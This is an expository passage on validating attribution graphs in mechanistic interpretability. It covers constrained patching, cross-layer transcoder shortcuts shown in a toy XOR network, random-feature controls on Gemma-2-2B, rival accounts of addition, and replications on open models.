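A CLT feature is awkward to change because it writes to many layers. Adding the change at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the MLP output in layer 2 and 1 unit in layer 3, and the real layer-3 MLP produces its unit only because it reads the one from layer 2. If a researcher adds both units during the run, the layer-3 MLP produces another unit in response to the first. Layer 3 then contributes 2 units instead of 1, and the excess can grow over further layers.

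Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature, a factor $M$ by which to multiply its activation, and a range of layers.
3. For each layer in the range, adjust the recorded MLP output by the change in what the feature writes there.
4. Run the model again with the adjusted outputs held fixed in the range and the attention patterns held fixed everywhere. After the range, the original MLPs compute their outputs as usual.
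5. Measure the logits and the activations of later features, and compare them with their original values.

For feature $s$ with activation $a_s$, the adjusted output in layer $\ell$ is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\, a_s\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

Setting $M = 0$ removes the feature's contribution. Setting $M = -1$ reverses the sign of the feature's original value, so the change is twice as large.

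A short intervention range leaves out much of what the feature writes to later layers, but a long range leaves the model few layers in which to respond. If the range covered every layer, all the MLP outputs would be fixed and the experiment would test nothing. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features affect "DAG" mainly through features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as the range extended further.

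Their alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range layer by layer. A change in layer 1 can then alter features in layer 2, which can alter others in layer 3, and inactive features can switch on. This captures more of a feature's effect, but the transcoder replaces the original MLPs inside the range, and its errors can build up with each step. Ameisen and colleagues consider the method less suitable for checking a graph. Hanna and colleagues implemented both constrained and iterative patching in *circuit-tracer*, but iterative patching is the default, so an outsider who keeps that setting runs a different test from Anthropic's.

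### Why a direct edge can hardly fail

Ameisen and colleagues point out that constrained patching with attention frozen is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. The experiment changes the residual stream along the first feature's decoder vectors, and the second feature reads the stream with its encoder vector. The edge weight in the graph comes from the same vectors. If the patched range of layers ends at the layer where the second feature reads, the experiment is guaranteed to confirm the edge.

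An intervention can confirm an inhibition that does not exist in the model, as the two-layer model with the absurd transcoder shows. The layer-1 feature wrote −10 where the real MLP wrote 3, and the graph had an edge of −10 from this feature to the layer-2 feature. If a researcher sets the layer-1 feature to zero, the layer-1 output rises from 3 to 13. The stream and the input to the layer-2 feature both rise from 5 to 15, exactly the 10-unit increase that the graph predicts.

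In the graph, the layer-2 feature writes nothing and the error terms are constant, so the graph predicts that the logit will rise by 10, from 9 to 19. But the real layer-2 MLP computes $x - 1$, so it now adds 14 instead of 4, and the logit rises by 20, to 29. The graph predicts the right direction but only half the increase, so a researcher who checked only whether the logit rose would not have noticed the error.

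Ameisen and colleagues conclude that only the knock-on effects of an intervention are a real test. If a graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A will automatically lower B. The experiment tests whether C also falls and the word becomes less likely.

### What the case studies found

In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues flipped the sign of the feature values in one supernode at a time. Suppressing the features for a word lowered the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered "say DA_", which is consistent with the arrows in the diagram. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" features affected the answer strongly and the other group less. This fits the graph, in which the two groups act along separate paths.

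The most detailed tests used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, one path works out the last digit of the sum and another its approximate size, and the two combine to give 95. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features along both paths:

| Suppressed features | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | Last-digit path falls, size path mostly intact; answer 98 |
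| Second number ends in 9 | Last-digit path falls, size path mostly intact; answer 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | Size path falls; last-digit path unaffected |
| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Answers spread over a wider range |

The first three rows are good evidence for two separate paths. Each intervention mainly affected the path its features belonged to, while general damage to the model would probably have disturbed both paths each time. The answers 98 and 91 also kept the correct tens digit.

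The exact answers are weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues note that 98 ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. They advise treating "such numerology" with caution. If the wrong last digit were equally likely to be any of the other nine, the chance of at least one such match in two attempts would be about 21%. The 91 is evidence against this explanation of the 98, but not against the two paths.

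### Tests on whole graphs

Case studies test a few selected claims, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence in the graph predicted this effect best, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the output, and then by its activation. Counting indirect paths to the output, as influence does, therefore helps identify which features matter.

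For pairs of features, they then compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with how much the later feature changed when they removed the earlier one. The Spearman correlation between the two averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. Few pairs had a large influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

The correlation of 0.72 is encouraging, but it compares only the sizes of the effects. Influence ignores signs, and the researchers took the absolute value of each measured change, so a graph that confused every excitation with an inhibition would have scored the same. The researchers also patched each feature only in its own layer and the next two, which nearly guaranteed the result for later features that read the residual stream in those layers. The correlation combines these pairs of features with more distant pairs, for which the test was harder.

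In a third experiment, Ameisen and colleagues tested the local replacement model as a whole. They perturbed it and the original model in the same way at one token position, then compared the resulting changes in every later layer. Some perturbations came from changing an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic kind. Others pushed the residual stream along a feature's encoder vector or in a random direction.

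One layer later, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The two figures fit together. If both changes have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is

$$1^2 + 1^2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

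So after one layer, the replacement model may respond with about the right strength but noticeably off in direction.

The disagreement then compounds from layer to layer. The direction of the changes gradually becomes less accurate, while Ameisen and colleagues say the effect on their size can be "catastrophically detrimental". They suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a change that enlarges the stream also enlarges the number the model divides it by, which weakens the change, whereas the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

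Larger CLTs matched the direction of the original model's responses slightly less well and had larger errors, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately and produce graphs with higher replacement and completeness scores. A better score therefore doesn't imply that the replacement model works more like the original. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities and a smaller squared error after one layer, but errors accumulated slightly faster in the largest ones.

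Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies. One likely reason is that the case studies were easier tests, which mostly checked whether selected groups of features moved in the expected direction. In a published graph, a claim about effects a few layers apart deserves more confidence than one about a long chain of effects.

### Strength, layers and groups

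Removing a feature is often not enough to change the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their values, and they often activated inactive features at well above their usual values. In the acronym example, suppressing the single "say _A" feature at $M = -1$ had only a minor effect on the answer. Suppressing it at $M = -5$ had a clear effect, but that means subtracting six times the feature's normal output. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10 to replace "Austin" with "Sacramento" in Gemma-2-2B.

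Feature activations are never negative in normal operation, so an intervention that makes them negative puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself. A large enough intervention may also change the model's answer even if the feature has little effect at its normal strength.

Ameisen and colleagues reply that their experiments probably capture the mechanisms incompletely, even when the features play the role shown in the graph. This is plausible, because a patch that ends at some layer misses what the feature writes to later layers, and other features or error nodes may carry the same information. But researchers would also need stronger interventions if the graph overstated the feature's role. The effect at $M = 0$ is more informative, because the graph predicts it. If "say _A" has a small influence in the graph, a small effect is the correct result, and researchers don't need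 to increase the strength until the answer changes.

The choice of layers also favours positive results. For each supernode in the acronym example, the researchers tried different layer ranges and used the one that lowered the logit most, which tends to overstate the typical effect. This is less of a problem for the effects on other supernodes, since the researchers did not choose the range to maximise them. Constrained patching requires choosing a range, but researchers could fix it in advance or show the results for all ranges.

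Most of the case studies also changed whole groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues do this because a single feature often represents only part of a concept. If suppressing six "say D_" features makes "DAG" less likely, the group matters, but perhaps only two of the six features do. The test also doesn't show whether the individual edges within and between groups have the right weights. For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse". They write that a graph would ideally predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

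### Freezing attention in the test

Both the graph and the constrained patching experiment keep attention patterns fixed at their recorded values, so the experiment can't detect effects that a feature has by changing where the model attends.

Freezing attention during an intervention can hide a feature's effect. On the World War II question, activating the "correct answer" features on option C made Haiku answer "C", but Ameisen and colleagues found that this didn't change the answer when attention was frozen. Someone who tested the features only with frozen attention could have concluded that they were irrelevant to the choice. For the same reason, a successful test with frozen attention doesn't establish that the feature would have the same effect when the model runs freely.

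Letting attention patterns change in response to an intervention makes the experiment more realistic, but the result is harder to compare with the graph. If the predicted effect doesn't appear, the graph may be wrong or attention may have compensated for the change. Even if the effect does appear, it may have taken a route that the graph doesn't contain.

### Random controls on an open model

Birardi and Paulo, who work outside Anthropic, ran the largest controlled test, an answer-swapping experiment with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. They did not freeze attention during the interventions. They used a public transcoder trained by the developers of *circuit-tracer*, so although the test was independent of Anthropic's experiments, it still relied on some of Anthropic's tools.

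Each swap was compared with two alternatives. One used three random sets of features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. The other used enough of the graph's most influential features to match the labelled groups' total influence. In swaps that should end in "Austin", the random features never produced that answer. The most influential features, even with about 100 per swap, succeeded for only 6 of 49 states, compared with 40 for the labelled groups. They may still matter to the original answer, but many could represent things that all the prompts share, such as the request for a capital, and strengthening those would not favour a different city.

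In three of the four subject areas, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, although they almost never produced the intended new one. A fall in the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right features. This matters for any case study whose main result is that a logit fell, although Birardi and Paulo used a different model and mostly stronger interventions than the acronym tests did. Results like the separate paths in the addition example are more convincing, because the disturbance has to appear in one place and not in another.

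The success rates given earlier are for the best settings of each swap. With fixed settings, the rates were lower:

| Question | All three groups, default strength | Best single combination of groups, default strength | Best combination and strength for each swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.5% | 43.6% | 72.8% |
| Authors | 5.6% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Founders | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% |
| Artists' first names | 3.3% | 6.7% | 18.9% |

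For state capitals, choosing the best settings for each swap more than doubled the success rate. The same kind of search raised the success rate for random features only from 0.2% to 0.7%, so the search alone cannot explain the labelled groups' success.

Changing more features can also make the result worse. In the authors row, changing the features for the book and the author worked in 66.7% of cases, but changing those for the character as well reduced this to 5.6%. Stronger interventions did not always help either. Successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9, well below the default of 20. On 80 swaps that had nearly worked, strengths of 50, 100 and 200 produced no new successes.

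These experiments test the labels much more directly than the edges. They show that features labelled "Texas" and "Austin" can steer Gemma towards Austin, but the same swaps could succeed even if the graph's edges between the two groups were wrong. To test those edges, a researcher would have to change the "Texas" features and measure the "Austin" features, then check whether the effect on the answer disappears when the "Austin" features are held at their original values. The experiments behind the success rates did not include this test.

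*DifFRACT* uses another kind of control in image models, comparing features chosen from a graph with features chosen because they are often active together. Its experiments try to overcome a model's colour prior, apparently the tendency to draw an object in its usual colour. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph was a better guide than co-activation, but not a precise one. The graph-chosen features succeeded more often and destroyed the object less often, but they still destroyed about a third of the objects.

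### What a report of an intervention must state

Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that measures of a circuit's faithfulness can depend heavily on seemingly minor details of how researchers remove its parts. Outsiders who cannot run the model therefore need more than a chart of the result. A report should give:

- The patching method and the range of layers, and how the researchers chose that range. If they picked the one with the largest effect, readers need the results for the others too.
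- The features, their token positions and the exact meaning of the strength. In *circuit-tracer*'s published example, −2 sets a feature to minus twice its value. Birardi and Paulo add −2 times its contribution, which leaves it at minus once its value. The effect of setting the feature to zero should appear alongside any stronger intervention.
- Whether attention and normalisation were frozen.
- What the researchers predicted, including the direction and approximate size of the change, and whether they wrote it down before the experiment. They should separate nearly guaranteed direct effects from knock-on effects. According to Birardi and Paulo, the planning study by Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions that could have failed: the features had to predict a word before the model wrote it, and they had to affect whether the model wrote it.
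- The results for random features, with the same number in each layer and the same strength and search for settings.
- How many interventions the researchers tried, including the failures, and what counted as a success.

An intervention can be counted as successful even when the intended answer remains unlikely. Birardi and Paulo counted a swap from the painting *La Grande Jatte* to *Water Lilies* as a success, although "Claude" reached a probability of only about 6% and "Georges", the original answer, remained the most likely. In another case, they tried to make Gemma name the founder of Oculus instead of the founder of the company behind Windows. The intervention removed the original answer, but the model began to write "Rift", the name of an Oculus product. The features labeled "company" seem to have represented the product, so the intervention strongly changed the output but showed that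 the label was wrong. Birardi and Paulo released the data from all their runs, so readers can look for such cases and recount the successes under a stricter rule.

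## Toy models with known answers and rival decompositions

When an intervention made Gemma write "Rift" instead of a founder's name, the mistake was obvious because "Rift" isn't a founder. Mistakes in a language model's attribution graph are harder to spot because nobody knows the model's true mechanism. Researchers can test parts of the graph, but to compare it with the true mechanism, they need a network whose mechanism is known, such as a small one whose weights they set by hand.

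This comparison matters most for graphs with few errors, which otherwise look trustworthy. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder could have no reconstruction error on its training data and still compute a different function from the model. They hope that training on varied text and having to reconstruct every layer's output, instead of only the final one, make this less likely. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained a CLT on every input its toy network could receive. The CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly, but its mechanism did not match the network's.

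### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers and no attention, and each value has its own place in the residual stream. The first layer, layer 0, has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

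If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1; if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. Layer 1 has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ. The true mechanism therefore has two steps, and the second depends on the first.

The CLT, which had 32 features per layer, turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. After training, about two features were active per input, always in layer 0. Four of the layer-0 features each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Four others each detected a pair of equal inputs and cancelled the values that should be zero.

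Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, and they found the right mechanism. In layer 1 they read only e, f, g and h, even though the original inputs were still in the residual stream and a layer-1 feature could have read them directly.

With perfect reconstruction, a graph of the CLT would have no error nodes, so its replacement and completeness scores would both be 1. The graph would still show the inputs leading directly to the answer, without the step that combines the two XORs.

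An intervention can miss this too. Take a simplified CLT feature

$$F = \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

which is 1 only when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1. On that input it writes 1 to e and g in layer 0, and 1 to i in layer 1, exactly as the real neurons do.

| Experiment | Graph's prediction for i | Result in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Remove what F writes in layer 0 only | 1 | 0 |
| Remove what F writes in both layers, with MLP outputs held fixed | 0 | 0 |

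The second experiment seems to confirm the graph, but only because it fixes the output of the neuron in question. The first contradicts the graph, since the real layer-1 neuron needs e and g. But a researcher who expected only that suppressing F would lower the answer would still count the first experiment as a success. The researchers who built the network ran a similar test when they cut the connection between its two layers, and the network stopped working.

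The mechanism matters even if the CLT is right about every training input, because the agreement may end outside the training data. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original network outputs 1, while a one-step version built from F and its three counterparts outputs 0. Even if the CLT and the network also agreed on new inputs, they could be using different mechanisms, just as repeated addition and long multiplication always give the same answer by different methods.

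### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

A CLT feature that is already active can write to another layer with little increase in its sparsity penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one, so N vectors of equal length incur the same penalty as a single vector √N times as long. The tanh function then flattens the increase further.

Suppose a feature has one decoder vector of length 1, and its activation times the constant $c$ is also 1. Without the common factor $\lambda$, its penalty is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. A second decoder vector of the same length raises the penalty to tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89. This shortcut adds 0.13, about a sixth of the 0.76 that a separate feature in the next layer would add.

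The size of a transcoder limits how large a lookup table it can hold. To check whether all of ten pairs differ, the step-by-step network would need 21 neurons, whereas a lookup table would need 1,024 features for the true cases alone. The table's size would not increase the sparsity penalty, because the penalty applies to active features and only one of the 1,024 would be active at a time. But with 25 pairs, the table would need about 33.6 million features, more than the 30 million in the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Shortcuts are therefore most plausible where a calculation has few common cases, as with memorised text or well-known facts.

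One proposed remedy is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, which would remove the √N reduction in the penalty. A researcher who tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would rule out the longest shortcuts but not the toy network's, which spans only two layers.

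### Signs of the shortcut in language models

The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so the researchers looked for the same bias in a real model by training both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. The CLT's layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

They then compared graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts and added up the positive direct edges into the most likely output. All layers contributed about equally with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1 with a CLT.

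Both results fit the theory, but they can't distinguish a harmful shortcut from a harmless one. A CLT is supposed to merge repeated copies of a feature into one early feature, which would also move activity towards the early layers.

A case study on the MIT software licence is more informative. Gemma continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph shows two groups of features working together, one for forms of "sell" and one for present-tense verbs in general. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 controls. Reversing the verb features at modest strength changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

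In the CLT's graph, the researchers found no counterpart to the verb features. The features that promote "sell" there get their input mainly from features in layers 0 and 1, many of which only identify a token. A reader would conclude from the CLT's graph that Gemma recites the licence from memory, but from the per-layer graph that it combines memory with general grammar.

The researchers don't claim to know which graph is right, since Gemma may really use a lookup table here. The tests on new text do support the idea, from the per-layer graph, that Gemma has a general representation of such verbs that affects its output, but they don't show how much the original "sell" depended on that representation.

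### The case for and against collapsing a chain

Average path length is one way to measure how far a graph has collapsed a calculation. Ameisen and colleagues take the influence that reaches the output from the input tokens and divide it up by the number of steps. In the earlier example with two features, 0.28 came by two-step paths and 0.24 by three-step paths, which gives an average of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.28 + 3 \times 0.24}{0.52} \approx 2.5$$

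For the capitals prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the average path length is 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. These averages leave out paths that begin at error nodes. Long chains are more likely to lose influence to errors, so 3.7 may be an underestimate.

The case for collapsing a chain is strong when its steps repeat each other. On the seven-step Copenhagen path, a reader would have to inspect seven nodes to learn one fact. If several layers each strengthen the same signal, treating them as one large layer loses little information.

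The Copenhagen and Denmark features in the same graph reinforce each other, but this is more than amplification. A layer that turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark" produces new information that later layers can use. By merging the Copenhagen features, the CLT also removed the route by which the Denmark features could affect them in turn.

The researchers who built the toy network suggest checking whether a layer's output points in a different direction from the later layer's output. If it does, the layers are probably performing separate steps. The stronger test is to block the later layer from reading the earlier layer's output. In the Copenhagen example, that would mean suppressing the Denmark signal partway through the original model and measuring whether the later Copenhagen signal weakens. The CLT's graph can't show this effect because it has no later Copenhagen features.

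### Neurons in disguise

Using per-layer transcoders doesn't settle what the right units are. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, and they also question what the usual scores measure. They tested models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. For the neuron baseline, they kept only the most strongly active neurons in each layer, usually 32 to 128, and treated positive and negative activations as separate features.

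They distinguish reconstruction from replacement. Reconstruction is how closely a substitute matches each MLP's output, and they count Anthropic's replacement score as a measure of it, despite the name. By replacement they mean how closely the whole substitute model's predictions match the original's when it runs without error terms. The two can favour different units:

| Measure | Better result |
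|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | Transcoders |
| KL divergence from the original's predictions | Neurons, after training a linear correction |
| Replacement score with 10–100 active features | GemmaScope transcoders, then neurons |
| Response to small changes, late layers | Neurons |
| Features for two-word phrases, Gemma 3 4B | Transcoders, 75.6% against 0% |

Some of the selected neurons' lead on KL divergence may come from extra training. Without the linear correction, they did badly on Gemma 3 4B. The researchers trained that correction partly to reduce KL divergence, and they don't describe training the transcoders in the same way. In the GPT-2 test described earlier, such training also brought the transcoders' predictions much closer to the original model's. The result still shows that a substitute can predict the model's output well while leaving more of its MLP outputs unexplained.

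A layer's responses to small input changes are better evidence of its mechanism than its outputs alone. In the earlier two-layer example, the MLP's $x^2 - 1$ and the feature's $1.5x$ agree at $x = 2$, but their slopes there are 4 and 1.5. The Jacobian contains all such slopes for a layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a proposal to train transcoders to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its outputs, so that they learn a procedure more similar to the layer's.

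On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, almost all of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's came from features that copied neurons. The full transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The copying features reached the same value by themselves, while all the others together reached only 0.05. No transcoder with so few active features could reach 1, and the selected neurons scored only 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers.

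A transcoder feature that essentially copies a single neuron is fairly good news for someone reading a graph, because its node corresponds to an identifiable part of the model. In the last third of the layers, such features made up at least 40% of the graph nodes for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38%. In early layers, they made up a third or less.

The other nodes are more doubtful. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and those accounted for 14% of activations. So a second training run could produce a graph with many different nodes. A feature without a close match isn't necessarily meaningless, though, because two runs may divide the same concept in different ways.

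Some features of this kind are clearly useful. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that also respond to unrelated things. Transcoder features combine two to four neurons and isolate the colour. Here, a graph of raw neurons would be closer to the model's parts but harder to understand.

The study also reports a preliminary result on CLTs. In two open CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). The researchers take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections don't follow the model's computation. That is possible and would fit the toy network, but a feature that correctly merged the work of neurons in five layers would also not look much like any one of them.

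### Autoencoder circuits in GPT-2

An older method failed in a more obvious way. In a project for SPAR, an AI safety research programme, David tried to explain how GPT-2 small predicts the next word, using circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The method, from earlier work by Marks and colleagues, estimates how much each feature contributed to the prediction by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient of the model's loss. A similar calculation gives the edges between features.

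He argued that if the last feature before the output doesn't make sense, the explanation fails regardless of the earlier features. He therefore began with the most important feature for each of five prompts. Only two of these features fitted the word the model predicted. One promoted closing brackets after "Copyright (C", and the other promoted "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the".

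He then went one step further back, with worse results, and examined the strongest inputs to each of these two features from earlier layers. Two inputs had no clear meaning, and the third represented casual exclamations. Two of the three were the same for both prompts, so they could hardly explain why one prompt led to a bracket and the other to "question".

David concluded that local approximations can't be combined into a full explanation, and that Anthropic's later success was probably due to features that cross layers. His experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because Anthropic also replaced autoencoders with transcoders and worked with larger models. In the toy network, allowing features to cross layers produced a clearer but false explanation, which is a further reason for doubt.

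The original circuits had a similar weakness. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that circuits of about 100 features explained most of a small model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, which is roughly the share of the behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. Readers may be less likely to notice that something is missing from a small, readable circuit than from an unreadable one.

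### Addition as a helix or a lookup table

Two accounts of the same calculation can also differ without either being simply wrong. In Haiku's graph for 36+59, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5, much like an entry in a printed addition table.

Ameisen and colleagues discuss a different account by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from the geometry of how models represent numbers. They found directions that track a number's size, and others that track its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. A remainder can be pictured as a position on a circle. A number that moves along a straight line as it grows and around a circle as its last digit changes traces a helix.

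A model can add last digits on such a circle by adding angles. With ten digits, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm.

An attribution graph doesn't show this circle. It has separate nodes for different digits, and nothing in it indicates that 6 lies next to 7 and opposite 1. A reader would see a list of cases, though a single rule may cover them all.

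The table isn't merely an accident of the CLT, though. A feature applies a threshold to the sum of its inputs, and this limits what it can detect in one step. Write $p(x,y)$ for the feature's pre-activation on $x+y$. Because each number adds its own separate amount,

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature would then also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide. The same limit holds for neurons that apply a threshold to a sum, so the model may also need such a step.

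Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as broadly consistent with the Clock account. Some of the less important, roughly periodic features may be artifacts of the circular representation. But the geometric account is also incomplete, because features for numbers that start with certain digits have no simple description in terms of circles.

Evidence from Llama 3.1 8B also suggests that the two views are compatible. Shabalin and Piotrowski build on work by Feucht and colleagues, who traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer that respond periodically to numbers. Transcoder features that copied these neurons had most of the causal effect, and removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Individual features had the periodic structure, but seeing it required plotting their responses over many sums.

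### Does behaviour determine a unique circuit?

Rival accounts would be less troubling if better tests always ruled out all but one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate account. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" examines a network that only compares two bits. The paper first searches for perfect circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed, and finds 85. For each circuit, it then lists the ways to read the neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. There are 536 on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

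They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. To count as a match, changing a step of the algorithm always had to have the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms passed this test, with 159 different mappings in total. Interventions are a stricter test than matching outputs, but even perfect results didn't single out one explanation.

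When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This offers some hope that language models have fewer competing explanations, since they also do many things. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out, because several could be equally simple.

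These counts don't carry over directly to attribution graphs. A perfect circuit only has to match the final output, while a transcoder also has to match each MLP's output. This stricter condition rules out many candidates, but it isn't sufficient, because the toy CLT met it and was still wrong.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that non-uniqueness seems to persist in larger models, including Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but leaves open whether circuits made of learned features have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If the same is true of attribution graphs, a graph's account of a prediction deserves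 more trust when the model gave that prediction a 95% probability than when it gave it 30%.

Results also vary with researchers' choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how to analyse a circuit and concluded that the resulting evidence was not robust to these changes.

Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. Physicists describe the same motion with two formulations of mechanics, and both predict it correctly. For someone who only wants to steer a model, any account that predicts the effects of steering may be enough. A claim about how the model reached its answer needs more support, because two accounts can match on every output and still differ on, for instance, whether the model worked something out or recalled it.

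### When a reviewer sees only one graph

Reviewers can use the direction of a transcoder's bias to judge which parts of a single graph to trust more. Training pushes a CLT towards skipping steps, so the presence of an intermediate step in its graph is stronger evidence than the absence of one. For example, the "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin" appeared even though the CLT could have written "Austin" directly from earlier features. The direct "shortcut" edge in the same graph is weaker evidence about Haiku, because the penalty favours such edges.

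A reviewer should be most careful with claims that something is absent. A CLT's graph would look the same whether the model skipped an intermediate step or the CLT left it out, so a developer couldn't use the graph to show that the model took no such step or merely recalled an answer. High scores wouldn't rule out an omission by the CLT, as the toy network shows.

If suitable transcoders exist, the easiest check is to make a per-layer graph of the same prompt. If it contains the same step, the claim no longer depends on one architecture, though both kinds of transcoder are trained on similar objectives and could produce the same error. If the graphs disagree, as they did on the MIT licence, the reviewer has two hypotheses, which the developer can test by blocking the disputed step in the original model. For a closed model like Haiku, only the developer can make the second graph or run that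 test, so a reviewer who receives one graph can't tell whether a second would differ.

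## Replications on open models

Outsiders can't make a second graph of a closed model, so several groups have applied the method to models with public weights. People call the results replications of Anthropic's work, but the word covers four different things:

| What researchers do | Example | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Re-implement the method | New code that builds graphs for GPT-2 | The published description is complete, and the graphs don't depend on a quirk of Anthropic's code |
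| Find a similar mechanism in another model | "Dallas" leading to "Texas" and then "Austin" in Gemma-2-2B | The mechanism is not peculiar to one model |
| Recover a mechanism already known by other means | How GPT-2 Small picks a later year | The method can find a correct answer |
| Confirm the original claim | Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | The claim itself |

Only someone with access to Haiku can confirm a claim about Haiku. Finding a similar mechanism in an open model makes the claim more plausible, because models trained on similar text may solve the same problem in similar ways. But a replication that uses the same kind of transcoder shares its biases. If CLTs tend to skip steps, they will do so in both Gemma and Haiku, and the two graphs may agree because they omit the same steps. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking whether a graph recovers a mechanism that someone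 already found without transcoders.

### Tools for making graphs

The most widely available tool is *circuit-tracer*, released in May 2025. It needs only one prompt to find a circuit, whereas researchers previously had to build a dataset of prompts and choose a measure of success. It works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while the largest in earlier open-source work had 2 billion. Hanna and colleagues achieved this partly by keeping the transcoders' decoders on disk and loading them only when needed. Gemma-2-2B needs a graphics card with about 15 GB of memory, which Google Colab offers for free, and larger models need up to 40 GB.

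People who don't program can use the same library through Neuronpedia, which makes graphs on demand for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time Lindsey and colleagues published their 2025 review.

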